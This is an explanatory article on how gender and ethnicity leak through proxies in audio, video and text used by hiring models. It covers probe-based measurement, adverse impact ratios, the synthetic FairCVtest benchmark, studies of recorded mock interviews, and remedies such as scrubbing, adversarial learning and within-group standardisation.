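# Sensitive-attribute leakage in hiring data: why removing protected features does not remove bias from audio, video and text

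## Protected attributes, proxies and how leakage is measured

Sensitive-attribute leakage occurs when data still contains information about a person's gender, age, ethnicity or disability after those attributes have been deleted. It matters in hiring because software now scores recorded interviews, voices, transcripts and résumés, all of which carry such information in many places. A model can often infer an applicant's gender without being given it. If the human ratings in its training data favoured one gender, the model can then reproduce that bias. Researchers showed this with FairCVtest, a synthetic hiring test in which they had built the bias into the data themselves.

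Greenhouse, a hiring software vendor, polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries and found that 52% of employers were using structured AI interviews, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). SHRM (2026), the American association of human resources professionals, reported a lower figure of 27% for AI adoption in recruiting, with résumé screening among the common uses.

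An ordinary applicant database stores each person as a row and each fact as a column, so an engineer can remove gender by deleting its column. The research literature calls this remedy fairness through unawareness. It can fail even with tabular data. Amazon abandoned a résumé-scoring tool in 2017 after it had given women lower scores. Gender was not among the tool's inputs, but the model could infer it from the college on the résumé, as Mujtaba and Mahapatra (2024) recount in *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment*. Video, audio and free text have no gender column to delete. Information about gender is spread across several thousand measurements of the pitch of the voice, the shape of the face and the choice of words.

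A protected attribute is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination in hiring. In the United States, these include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, pregnancy, disability, genetic information and age (for people aged 40 and over). A proxy is an unprotected feature that carries information about a protected attribute. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska et al., 2025) gives voice timbre and physical appearance as possible proxies for gender, and names and spoken languages on a CV as proxies for a migration background. Leakage means that a protected attribute can still be recovered from data, or from a model's internal representation of the data, after the attribute itself has been removed.

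A proxy can be legitimate under that definition. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, imagine a model that scores applicants for a warehouse job with a lot of heavy lifting. If the data includes strength but not sex, the model may still rate men suitable more often, because the job requires strength and strength correlates with sex. Much of what people say in interviews probably carries information about both gender and competence, so deleting every proxy can also delete information the employer wanted.

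Even weak proxies can reveal a protected attribute if there are enough of them. Suppose that each of a hundred words appears in 55% of women's interviews and 45% of men's. Guessing a speaker's gender from any one of these words will be right 55% of the time. If the words occur independently of one another, guessing "woman" whenever more than half of them appear will be right about 84% of the time. Real words tend to occur together, so each adds less, but a real set of transcripts contains thousands of them.

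### From a recording to a score

A second paper by the same team, *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (2021), describes a typical research system from end to end. The team recruited 511 college students for a mock interview, and each student recorded a video of one to three minutes in answer to each of six questions. Software then split the recordings into three modalities, or channels.

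The verbal channel is the words the students spoke. A speech recogniser transcribed them, and a program counted single words, pairs and triples, as well as words in ready-made psychological categories. The paraverbal channel is how the voice sounds. Its measures included loudness, jitter and shimmer (tiny irregularities in the voice's pitch and loudness from one cycle to the next), and a set of coefficients that summarise the voice's spectrum. For the visual channel, software estimated body motion and facial action units, which are movements of particular facial muscles, such as those that raise a brow. The researchers summarised the measurements with statistics such as the median and the range, and averaged them over the six videos. This gave each student a row of about 7,877 numbers, some 7,502 of them verbal, 125 paraverbal and 250 visual, so there were about fifteen times as many measurements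 per student as there were students in the study.

At least three trained annotators, acting as the interview committee, rated each student's hireability, and the researchers averaged the ratings. A random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, then learned to predict that average from the row of numbers. The researchers left gender out of the row but pointed out that vocal pitch, shimmer and the spectral coefficients still carried information about it.

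The commercial vendor HireVue has hosted more than 40 million video interviews, and it bases its interview scores on the transcript alone, without facial expressions, body language or tone of voice, according to its *2025 Explainability Statement*. A language model turns the transcript into an embedding, the list of numbers by which a neural network represents a text, a face or a voice. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, most of them HireVue employees, describes a version that uses 768 such numbers per answer alongside simple indicators of which words occur. The indicators treat "hard" in "a hard surface" and "a hard exam" as the same word, whereas the embedding gives the two uses different numbers because it reflects the context. A ridge regression, which is a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights, combines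 the embedding and the indicators into a score for a competency such as adaptability.

Proxies are harder to find in embeddings. An engineer who suspects that vocal pitch is a proxy can remove the pitch columns, but there may be no single number among the 768 that represents gender or adaptability, and so no obvious column to remove.

Both systems are trained to predict human judgements. Others are trained on past decisions or careers, such as who was hired, who was promoted and who stayed. These labels can be biased, meaning that they favour one group at equal merit, and the choice of label can do harm even when every record is correct. Mujtaba and Mahapatra give the example of an employer who defines a good hire as one likely to stay for years. If women in the company's records left sooner, for whatever reason, the model will tend to score women lower. High accuracy does not rule this out,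 because a model that reproduces a biased label counts as accurate. Liff and colleagues acknowledge that proxies for group membership can enter their own design through the features or the human ratings.

### Probes and AUROC

Researchers measure leakage by training a probe, a classifier that predicts the protected attribute. Booth and colleagues used the same features and type of random forest as in their hireability model, but trained the probe to predict gender instead. They then tested it on people who were not in its training data.

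That last step guards against what machine-learning engineers call data leakage, a separate problem from sensitive-attribute leakage. Data leakage occurs when information about the test cases gets into training and makes the model look better than it is. For example, if one applicant's first answer were used for training and her second for testing, a probe might succeed by recognising her voice, having learned little about women's voices in general. An experiment with no data leakage can still find plenty of sensitive-attribute leakage.

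The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a graph, but the number has a simple meaning. It is the chance that the probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other:

AUROC = P(score of a random man > score of a random woman) + ½ P(the two scores tie)

Suppose a probe ranks three men and three women from most to least likely to be a man, and the order is man, man, woman, man, woman, woman. There are nine possible pairs of one man and one woman. The first two men rank above all three women, which gives six correctly ordered pairs, and the third man ranks above two women, which gives two more. The AUROC is the share of pairs in the correct order, here 8/9, or about 0.89. A probe that ranked people at random would average 0.5, which counts as no detected leakage. At 1.0, every man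 ranks above every woman and recovery is complete.

Plain accuracy, the share of people whom a probe classifies correctly, is easier to understand than AUROC but can mislead when one group is much larger than the others. Liff and colleagues lacked self-reported demographics for much of their data, so they used existing models that guess gender, ethnicity and age band from video thumbnails. In an earlier study, those models were right 99% of the time for gender and 91% for age, with only two age bands, under 40 and 40 or older. How good 91% is depends on how many people were in each band. In the sample that HireVue describes for its most recent rater study, 85% of people were under 40, so a program that labelled everyone under 40 would have been right 85% of the time. Its AUROC would have been 0.5, because it gives everyone the same score.

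A high AUROC on held-out people is good evidence of leakage, but a low one is weaker evidence of its absence, because a more flexible probe or more training data might still recover the attribute from the same features.

### The adverse impact ratio

AUROC measures what the data contain, so researchers and regulators compare selection rates to see what happens to applicants. The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the higher rate. In an example from Booth and colleagues, an employer selects 3 of 50 male applicants and 7 of 50 female applicants. The selection rates are 0.06 and 0.14, so the ratio is 0.06/0.14 = 0.43. Under the American four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb whose legal force is a separate matter, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

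With so few selections, though, the ratio is unstable. Moving two of the ten places from women to men raises it from 0.43 to 1.0. If the employer had chosen the ten people at random, a split of 7 to 3 or worse, in either direction, would have occurred nearly a third of the time. Fisher's exact test calculates this kind of probability, and HireVue lists it among the checks it runs alongside the four-fifths rule. The ratio also depends on the employer's cutoff. An employer who invites every applicant to the next round has a ratio of 1.0 regardless of their scores.

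### Recoverable, used, unfair

It takes separate evidence to show that a hiring model can identify which candidates are women, that it scores women differently, and that it is unfair. People arguing about hiring software tend to infer the second claim from the first and the third from the second.

A probe shows only whether an attribute can be recovered, not whether a model uses it. HireVue's scoring did not use the thumbnails from which gender could be recovered 99% of the time, so the scoring model had no access to the faces in them. The human raters did watch the videos, however, and their reactions to faces could have influenced the training ratings. Similarly, an embedding may encode gender clearly while the regression on top of it gives that information no weight.

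If the inputs are statistically independent of gender, any score computed from them is too, and men and women will on average pass at the same rate. Removing leakage altogether is attractive because this would hold for every scoring model later built on the data. However, independence is a much stronger condition than one particular model needs to treat men and women equally.

Testing whether the score depends on the attribute requires a different method. Researchers can change only the detail that signals gender, such as a name, and score the application again, or they can check whether the model's scores separate men and women more than the ratings it learned from. In the mock interviews with 511 students, Booth and colleagues found that the annotators had rated women slightly higher for hireability, by 0.11 standard deviations, while the model's predictions put women ahead by 0.37. The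 top tenth by the annotators' ratings included 10% of the women and 10% of the men, a ratio of 1.0. The top tenth by the model's predictions included 11% of the women and 8% of the men, a ratio of 0.70. So the model seems to have widened a slight gender gap in its training ratings, even though gender was not an input. The evidence is not conclusive. The predictions covered a narrower range than the ratings, which may have inflated the gap in standard deviations, and the top tenth was only about fifty people, so a few different selections would have restored the balance.

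Whether a score is unfair is a further judgement, which depends partly on values. Booth and colleagues reserve the word "bias" for systematic error that affects groups differently, and they note that a height measure showing that men are taller on average is not biased. In the warehouse example, the score depends on a proxy for sex and the selection rates differ, yet an employer could defend the result by showing that the job requires the strength. Booth and colleagues also cite work by Jon Kleinberg and others on college admissions, in which an algorithm given applicants' demographics could have helped to admit more Black students while meeting or exceeding the college's goals for grades. That algorithm openly depends on a protected attribute, but many people would think its results fairer. Equal selection rates also do not prove that an employer has treated people fairly. If fifty men and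 fifty women applied, and the employer chose the five best men on merit and five women by lot, the adverse impact ratio would be 1.0.

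## A synthetic hiring test with bias built in: FairCVtest

Real hiring records do not show what the scores would have been without bias. If a model rates women lower than men, the employer can say that the women in the sample were less qualified, which is hard to check. Peña, Serna and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in Multimodal AI*, avoided this problem by inventing the qualifications. Their test, FairCVtest, gives men and women equal merit on average, subtracts a penalty from the women's scores, and measures how much a model trained on those scores favours men.

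### How the test works

The database behind the test, FairCVdb, contains 24,000 profiles, each pairing a photograph of a real person with a made-up record. The photographs come from a research collection that labels people as male or female and as Black, Asian or Caucasian, with equal numbers in each of the six combinations. Each record consists of twelve numbers, which the researchers call competencies: education, availability, previous experience, whether the applicant has a letter of recommendation, and proficiency in each of eight languages. The researchers drew the education levels from US census figures without regard to gender or ethnicity.

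An applicant's merit score is a weighted sum of the competencies plus a little random noise. A recruitment expert advised on the weights. The researchers then made a second set of scores that penalises women and a third that penalises some ethnic groups. An applicant from a penalised group scores lower than someone outside it with the same record, as might happen with a prejudiced rater. The original merit scores serve as the correct values for comparison.

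The researchers trained a small neural network on 19,200 of the profiles to predict the scores, then used it to rank the remaining 4,800. They examined the top 100 and repeated the process with different inputs. In one version, the network received the competencies and a 20-number embedding of the photograph. The embedding came from a second network, which was built to recognise individual people and had not been trained to classify gender or ethnicity.

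| Inputs | Training scores | Men / women in top 100 | Ethnic groups 1 / 2 / 3 in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competencies and demographic attributes | unbiased | 51 / 49 | 33 / 34 / 33 |
| Competencies and demographic attributes | biased | 87 / 13 | 90 / 9 / 1 |
| Competencies only | biased | 50 / 50 | 32 / 34 / 34 |
| Competencies and face embedding | biased | 77 / 23 | 53 / 31 / 16 |
| Competencies and cleaned face embedding | biased | 50 / 50 | 35 / 30 / 35 |

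The pool had equal numbers of men and women, so dividing one share by the other gives the adverse impact ratio. The ratio was 13/87, or 0.15, with the gender column included. It rose to 0.30 when the column was withheld and the face supplied, still far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

The top 100 is only a rough guide to how much of the penalty came back, because a small difference in average scores can produce a large one at the very top. The researchers also compared all the men's scores with all the women's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. It was 0.452 with the gender column and 0.171 with the face. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, those figures would correspond to gaps in average scores of about 0.95 and 0.58 standard deviations, and about three-fifths of the gender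 penalty would have returned through the photograph.

Dropping the column did work when the network had only the competencies, since none of them carried information about gender. However, this fair version had the largest prediction error of the four models that Peña and colleagues compared before cleaning the embedding, because the training scores contained a penalty it could not predict. An employer who chose the model that best predicted past scores would have chosen one that discriminated.

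The researchers cleaned the face embedding with SensitiveNets, a method that trains the embedding while penalising any demographic information a separate detector can still find in it. The gender gap in the top 100 disappeared, and the largest gap between ethnic groups fell from 37 percentage points to 5. The test favoured this method because the researchers had invented the candidates' merits independently of their faces, so the photographs, unlike the words of a real interview, contained no information about merit that cleaning could remove.

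### Why dropping the column fails

A short derivation explains these results. Let m be an applicant's merit, let a equal 1 for members of the penalised group and 0 for everyone else, and let d be the size of the penalty. The training score is then

y = m − d·a

Suppose that a model receives other data x about each applicant, but not a. A model trained to minimise squared error learns the average score of applicants who share the same x:

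E[y | x] = E[m | x] − d·P(a = 1 | x)

The raters applied the full penalty to applicants in the penalised group and none to anyone else, but the model's penalty is proportional to the probability that an applicant belongs to that group, given their data. Men and women alike will therefore lose more points the more their data resemble a typical woman's.

If the two groups are equally large and equally able, and the cues in x have nothing to do with merit, the gap between the groups' average scores is

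gap = d × (mean of P(a = 1 | x) in the penalised group − mean of P(a = 1 | x) in the other group)

Suppose the raters took 10 points off every woman's score, and x contains a single cue that identifies gender correctly 70% of the time. The model takes 7 points off applicants whose cue indicates "woman" and 3 points off the others. Women lose 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8 points on average, and men lose 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.2. The gap is 1.6 points, so the model reproduces 16% of the original penalty.

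With five independent cues of the same quality, women lose 7.57 points on average and men lose 2.43, so the model reproduces 51% of the bias. With a perfect cue, it reproduces all of the bias. With no cue, everyone loses 5 points and the ranking doesn't change, as happened when the network had only the competencies.

A single cue that is right with probability q passes on (2q − 1)² of the penalty. A cue that is right 55% of the time passes on only 1%, and one that is right 90% of the time passes on 64%. Leakage barely above chance does little harm unless many weak cues are combined.

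The formula fits FairCVtest only approximately, because Peña and colleagues trained their network on absolute error instead of squared error. Such a network learns to predict the median score, which tends to be close to the value for whichever group is more likely. If scores vary little apart from the penalty, almost everyone whose cue suggests "woman" loses nearly the full 10 points. The 70% cue could then pass on up to 40% of the penalty.

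The formula also implies that a model given only the photograph should be the most biased. The photograph carries no information about merit here, so E[m | x] is the same for everyone and the scores can vary only with the penalty. Swati, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Exploring Fusion Techniques in Multimodal AI-Based Recruitment*, trained separate models on each kind of data in a later version of FairCVdb. The photograph model scored nearly everyone between 0.39 and 0.44 when trained on unbiased scores, but showed the most extreme bias of any model for both gender and ethnicity when trained on biased ones.

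Swati and colleagues also compared two ways of combining the data. Early fusion joins the features before training, while late fusion trains a model on each kind of data and combines the outputs. They recommend early fusion as both accurate and fair, because its predictions came closest to the target scores and late fusion had larger group differences in the biased tests. But the target scores in those tests were biased, so closeness to them is poor evidence of fairness. A model trained on the competencies alone showed less gender bias than either kind of fusion.

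### Leakage with nothing to gain from it

If d is zero, the penalty term vanishes however well the data reveal gender. The extended test in *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2023) provides direct evidence of this. The researchers added a short real biography from the web to each profile, matched to the profile's gender. The biographies cover ten occupations in four sectors, each with equal numbers of men and women. They also reduced the number of languages to three and added a score for how well the applicant's sector suits the job.

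They then trained three versions of the hiring model and probed the layer that combines face, text and competencies. The first two versions had the same inputs, including photographs and biographies with names and pronouns, and differed only in their training scores. The best probe recovered gender with 65% accuracy from the model trained on unbiased scores, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet that model's top 1,000 candidates were 52% men and 48% women, so gender leaked without a biased outcome. For the model trained on biased scores, the best probe reached 90% accuracy, and men made up 73% of the top 1,000.

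Training on biased scores therefore increased the leakage as well as the gap. Gender became useful for predicting the scores, so the network kept more information about it. A probe's result on a model's internal layer depends partly on the training labels, so two models trained on identical applications can give very different probe results.

The third version used the biased scores, but with a cleaned face embedding and biographies stripped of names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender. The best probe's accuracy for gender fell to 54%, and men's share of the top 1,000 fell to 53%. The cleaning was less complete for ethnicity. The best probe was still right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among three groups, and the groups' shares of the top 1,000 were 37%, 33% and 31%.

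The researchers blame the competencies, which they had not cleaned and which they think are a weak proxy for ethnicity. They may be right, but in the 2020 test a model given only competencies selected the three groups almost equally despite ethnicity-biased scores. The competencies differ between the two versions, which might explain the change, but ethnic information left in the cleaned face embedding would explain it equally well.

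Leakage is harmless at d = 0 only because FairCVtest makes merit equal across the groups. If the groups in the training data differed in average merit, an accurate model would use cues about group membership to improve its predictions, even if the ratings were unbiased. An able applicant from the lower-scoring group would then get a lower score because of the group's average.

### Removing gender from the biographies

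Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, measured how much gender information remains in the biographies after explicit signs such as "she" are removed. They passed the biographies through nine embedding models, from simple averages of word vectors to OpenAI's large commercial ones. A classifier identified gender with 97% to 99.5% accuracy from the original texts and 74.5% to 80.2% accuracy from the scrubbed ones. By the squared-error formula, a guess that is right 75% of the time passes on 25% of the penalty, and one that is right 80% of the time passes on 36%.

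About half of the 100 applicants with the highest true merit were women. When Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained scoring models on biased scores and the original biographies, only 19 to 25 of the 100 shortlisted applicants were women, depending on the embedding. The models shortlisted at least 90% of the men who belonged in the top 100 but at most 47% of the women. With scrubbed biographies, the number of women rose to between 40 and 48. The researchers chose the models' settings partly for fairness, so an employer who looked only at accuracy might have seen larger gaps.

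They also tried adversarial learning, which trains the model to score applicants while preventing a second network from predicting their gender. On the original biographies, this raised the number of women to between 26 and 41, fewer than with scrubbing alone. On the scrubbed biographies, the number was between 39 and 47, so adversarial learning added no consistent benefit for fairness.

Scrubbing depends on knowing which words to remove. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, used the biased model to find them. They trained scoring models on top of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and calculated which words in each biography most affected the score. They then collected the most frequent of these words for men and women in each sector. Besides obvious gendered words, the lists for women in education included "children", "psychology" and "health", while those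 for men included "technology", "engineering" and "economics". "Husband" also appeared for women, although it is irrelevant to the job and strongly suggests gender.

After the researchers masked the words and retrained the models on the same biased scores, men's share of the top 500 fell from 69% to 51% with BERT and from 67% to 49% with RoBERTa. Adversarial learning reduced it to 54% and 55%, respectively, which passes the four-fifths rule.

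The bias also made the shortlists worse. With BERT, the shortlist included 78% of the truly best 500 applicants after training on unbiased scores, but 71% after training on biased ones. Masking raised the share to 75%, and adversarial learning raised it to 83%, higher than with unbiased scores. Real ratings can also be biased, as those of short personality videos are. An employer could not make this comparison, because nobody has an unbiased version of real ratings.

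### Including the attribute in training

All these remedies try to keep the attribute away from the model. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, argue for a different approach, which is to include it in training and neutralise it at prediction. A model trained without a loads the penalty onto the proxies because it has nowhere else to put it. If the model has a as well, then under the assumptions of the derivation it learns

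E[y | x, a] = E[m | x] − d·a

The model now attaches the penalty to the attribute, so it need not attach any of it to the cues in x. When the model scores new applicants, the employer enters the same value of a for everyone, so every score shifts by the same amount and the ranking follows merit.

Pope and Sydnor illustrated their method with data from an American programme that uses statistical profiles to direct unemployed people to job-search services. They report that the method can eliminate proxy effects while predicting more accurately than a model that excludes the contentious variables. Prince and Schwarcz, writing in the *Iowa Law Review*, list a legal requirement to use models like Pope and Sydnor's as one possible response to proxy discrimination by AI.

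Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose work on college admissions was discussed earlier, conclude that "blinding the algorithm to race inadvertently detracts from fairness" (quoted in Gillis and Spiess, 2019, *Big Data and Discrimination*). In a later paper, Rambachan, Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that a preference for equity should change how predictions are used in decisions, but gives no reason to change how a model extracts information from data. An employer could follow this advice by using the attribute to make predictions and setting a different cutoff for each group.

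That advice needs care when the labels are biased. When the FairCVtest network received the demographic attributes and learned from biased scores, 87 of its top 100 candidates were men. An employer who includes the attribute and does nothing further gets this kind of network.

Gillis and Spiess found in a simulation based on Boston mortgage applications that restricting a model's inputs may do little to reduce differences in loan prices between groups, and can increase them. The same could happen in hiring if a feature predicts performance differently in different groups. Suppose a career break predicts weaker performance among men but not among women. A model without gender as an input must give a break the same weight for everyone, which will hurt women most because they take more breaks.

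Neutralising the attribute works when the model can separate its effect from that of the proxies, which is difficult when leakage is nearly complete. If a face embedding identifies gender perfectly, the gender column adds no information, and training may attach the penalty to the embedding instead. Entering the same gender for everyone would then leave the penalty in place. Ridge regression has a milder version of the problem because it discourages large weights, which tends to spread an effect across correlated inputs.

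The method also assumes that the raters penalised candidates for their group itself. If they marked down anyone who had attended a women's college, including men, the penalty is tied to the college and a gender column will not capture it. If they discounted women's experience but not their education, the model has to learn that pattern, and the employer should enter the value for men in the gender column, because men's ratings carry no penalty.

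*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, August 2026) applies an audit method to real data. The method scores each person twice, once as they are and once with the protected attributes set to a common value, and flags every decision that changes. The main example uses American census records as a stand-in for job applications. Barach trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000, with sex, race and an indicator for being over 40 among the inputs, and treated a high predicted income as advancing to the next round. One person failed with a score of 28.1 but would have passed with 66.3 after the protected attributes were changed.

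Women initially advanced at 0.078 times the rate of men. Replacing every flagged decision with its corrected version raised the ratio to 0.449. For race, the ratio rose from 0.386 to 0.582. Both ratios remained well below 0.8. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features such as education and weekly working hours, which count as merit but correlate with the protected attributes.

Much of the improvement came from rejecting people who had previously passed. The correction changed 8.0% of decisions, with 7.1% going from pass to rejection and only 0.9% from rejection to pass. As a result, the overall pass rate fell from 12.8% to about 6.6%.

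The remaining gap, which Barach calls "proxy leakage", is also harder to interpret than that term suggests. The model had sex and race as inputs during training, so it was less likely to learn to use working hours as a substitute for them. Much of the gap may be the first term of the derivation, E[m | x], which is equal for men and women in FairCVtest but not in the census. An employer might have good reason to count education, but much less reason to count hours worked in a previous job.

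## Gender in 733 recorded video interviews

FairCVtest uses invented records, so it could make men and women equally good. With real people, researchers can instead select men and women whom human raters judged equally good. Booth and colleagues did this in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, a study of 733 mock interviews, and then checked whether models trained on words, voices and faces still treated the two groups differently.

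### Matching men and women on their ratings

Most participants were upper-level undergraduates, whom the researchers recruited through several universities and the crowdsourcing site Prolific and paid about $7 to $10. Each recorded answers to six questions suited to a managerial or team-leader role. At least three (usually four) research assistants with one to two hours of training rated each person. They scored, on five-point scales, the statements that they would recommend hiring the person and that the person would perform well in the job. The average of these scores was the hireability rating the models had to predict.

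Of the participants, 465 identified as women, 262 as men and 6 as non-binary. The researchers left out the six non-binary participants because they were too few to analyse. A matching algorithm then picked 262 of the women so that the average ratings of men and women differed by no more than a twentieth of a standard deviation. In the resulting sample of 524, the top tenth by human rating contained equal shares of men and women.

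Gender alone therefore could not help a model predict the ratings, and the ratings contained no gender gap for a model to copy. But the matching does not prove that the raters were fair. If they had marked women down, the algorithm would have matched the men with more capable women, and the ratings would still have looked equal.

The researchers trained random forests on each modality separately and on all three together. In each of 100 trials, they divided the people into five new groups, trained on four groups and predicted the ratings of the fifth, repeating this until everyone had a prediction. They measured accuracy with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, and averaged it across the trials.

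| Modality | Number of features | Gender AUROC | Accuracy | Accuracy for women minus accuracy for men | Adverse impact ratio, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 5,653 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Paraverbal | 125 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Visual | 250 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| All three | 6,028 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

### More leakage did not mean a larger gap

The voice revealed gender almost completely, which Booth and colleagues attribute to pitch. Ristorcelli, Casanova and Ochs (2026), in *How gender shapes public speaking in virtual reality*, give typical average pitches of about 80 to 180 hertz for men and 125 to 300 hertz for women. A voice that averages 200 hertz is very probably a woman's, and other vocal measurements can help where the ranges overlap, from about 125 to 180 hertz.

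Yet the paraverbal model selected men and women at fairly similar rates, with a ratio of 0.87. The visual model had less information about gender, but its ratio was only 0.52.

A visual model can produce a gender gap even when the ratings contain none, because the raters judged the whole interview and men and women may earn the same rating in different ways. Suppose that smiles and detailed answers both raise ratings, and that the women in a sample smile more while the men give more detail. These advantages could cancel out in the ratings, but a model that receives only the faces would score the women higher because its input includes the smiles but not the answers. Ristorcelli and colleagues found a similar pattern among 55 people who gave short talks to a virtual audience. Men and women differed in their nonverbal behaviour, but not significantly in an expert's ratings of their performances.

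Unequal accuracy could also produce a gap among the top scorers. If a model finds fewer useful cues for one gender, it will tend to score those people closer to the average, and fewer of them will reach a high cutoff. If two equally large groups had the same average score, but one group's scores were spread 20% less widely, that group would have about 0.60 times as many people in the top tenth as the other. Booth and colleagues do not report which gender the visual model selected less often, which makes it hard to choose between these explanations.

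Some of the ratios may also be largely due to chance. The top tenth of 524 people is about 52, and an imbalance in either direction lowers the ratio. If an employer drew 52 names at random, the ratio would average about 0.82 and would fall below 0.8 nearly half the time. So the 0.87 for words and for voices is no sign of a gap. The 0.76 for the combined model, roughly 30 people of one gender and 22 of the other, is a weak sign. The visual model's 0.52, about 34 to 18, is harder to attribute to chance, since a random draw would be that lopsided only about 3% of the time.

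Across the 100 trials, the ratio fell below 0.8 in 99% of the visual trials and 73% of the combined ones. This shows that the result does not depend on how the researchers split the sample, but every trial used the same 524 people, so the trials cannot show what would happen with different applicants. Booth and colleagues therefore describe the variation between their trials as a lower bound.

The same caution applies to the accuracy gap. The combined model ranked women more accurately than men in every trial, with a gap of 0.09. But the difference between two correlations measured on 262 people each has a standard error of about 0.07 to 0.09, so the gap might disappear in a new sample. In their companion study of 511 students, Booth and colleagues found a gap of 0.01 in the opposite direction.

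### Why voices and faces added so little

Words alone gave an accuracy of 0.45, and adding voices and faces raised it only to 0.46. If the predictions from the three modalities had been unrelated to one another, the best weighted combination would have reached about 0.59, because the squares of the correlations would add up. Much of the information in the voice was probably already in the words. For example, people who give clear, well-organised answers may also sound more confident. The random forest may also have made little use of the vocal and facial features, because each tree works with a random subset of the features and 94% of them were verbal.

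Hickman, Tay and Woo, who had also worked on the 2021 studies, reached a similar result for a different target, cognitive ability, in *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?* (2025). In their models, trained on mock interviews, words predicted cognitive ability best, while voice and nonverbal behaviour added nothing.

Booth and colleagues explain the drawback of extra modalities using two terms from psychological testing. A measure is deficient if it misses part of what it should measure, and contaminated if it picks up something irrelevant. Adding features may reduce deficiency, but it can also increase contamination. Here the words already captured most of what the models could predict, so the voice and face features could do little to reduce deficiency. But they added a lot of information about gender, raising the AUROC for predicting it from 0.73 to 0.98.

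That rise in leakage is the strongest evidence against combining modalities, since the falls in the ratio and in equality of accuracy are small enough to be partly chance. The companion study's combined model is also a concern, because it widened the raters' slight gender gap in hireability and the gender gaps in all six other ratings that the researchers modelled. For extraversion, the gap grew from 0.09 to 0.49 standard deviations, and the adverse impact ratio in the top tenth fell from 0.84 to 0.36.

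The predictions have about half the range of the ratings, which could by itself roughly double such a gap. That would explain why the gap in conscientiousness grew from 0.34 to 0.61, but it would not explain the result for extraversion. The narrow range also does not protect applicants, because an employer applies the cutoff to the predictions, and a small gap excludes more people when scores are close together.

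The seven ratings are not independent tests, because the same raters scored the same students on all of them. The companion study did not test words alone. It used the same interview questions and reports the same rater reliability as the larger study, so the two samples probably overlap.

### Standardising features within each gender

Booth and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to standardise every feature separately for men and women before training:

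standardised value = (value − average for the person's gender) ÷ standard deviation for the person's gender

Suppose men's voices average 120 hertz and women's 210, each with a standard deviation of 20. A man at 130 hertz and a woman at 220 are both half a standard deviation above their group's average, so both receive a value of 0.5. The model can still learn that a voice that is high for the speaker's gender goes with better ratings, but the value no longer indicates the speaker's gender.

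The other remedy was to remove the features that best predicted gender. The results of both were as follows.

| Modality | Gender AUROC: original / standardised / features removed | Accuracy: original / standardised / features removed | Adverse impact ratio: original / standardised / features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.73 / 0.99 / 0.51 | 0.45 / 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.87 / 0.88 / 0.85 |
| Paraverbal | 0.99 / 0.69 / 0.45 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.11 | 0.87 / 0.88 / 0.85 |
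| Visual | 0.79 / 0.58 / 0.45 | 0.16 / 0.16 / 0.07 | 0.52 / 0.60 / 0.80 |
| All three | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.51 | 0.46 / 0.46 / 0.38 | 0.76 / 0.81 / 0.87 |

Standardising reduced leakage from voices and faces without removing it. The method gives men and women the same average and spread on each measurement, but the shapes of the distributions and the way measurements vary together can still differ between the two groups. A probe that uses many measurements at once can use those differences to predict gender.

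Standardising the word features made leakage much worse. Booth and colleagues point to known differences in how men and women use language, but those differences were already present before standardising, when the AUROC was 0.73. A more likely reason, though this is an inference, is that most people never say most of the words on the list. They score zero for those words, and standardising turns that zero into a different number for each gender.

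Suppose a word occurs in 10% of women's interviews and 5% of men's, and the feature is 1 if the person used it and 0 if not. The average is 0.10 for women and 0.05 for men, and the standard deviations are about 0.30 and 0.22. Standardising each gender separately gives a woman who did not use the word a value of (0 − 0.10)/0.30 = −0.33, and a man who did not use it −0.23. A decision tree can then identify the gender of everyone who did not say the word by checking whether the value is below −0.28, even though the word's absence revealed almost nothing about the speaker before standardising. The researchers used weighted word frequencies instead of ones and zeros, but a word that someone never says still has a value of zero before standardising.

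This accident tests whether leakage matters by itself. Leakage from words rose from 0.73 to 0.99, yet accuracy, the ratio and the accuracy gap hardly changed. Leakage from voices fell from 0.99 to 0.69, and the ratio again hardly changed. This fits the derivation for FairCVtest, because men and women had equal ratings here. If the ratings had favoured men, the same standardised words could have passed on nearly all of that bias.

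Standardising also requires the employer to know each applicant's gender when scoring, and there is no obvious way to apply it to non-binary applicants, of whom this study had only six. Booth and colleagues advise against standardising, and American law has prohibited adjusting test scores by group since 1991.

### Removing the features that reveal gender

For the other remedy, the researchers trained a random forest to predict gender from all the features of a modality. They removed the ten features that contributed most to its predictions, trained a new forest on the rest, and repeated this until no features remained. They then trained the hireability model on the feature set that had predicted gender with an AUROC closest to 0.5.

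Removing features in rounds matters because they overlap. If two measurements both track pitch, a forest may rely mainly on one of them, and the other will look unimportant until the first is removed.

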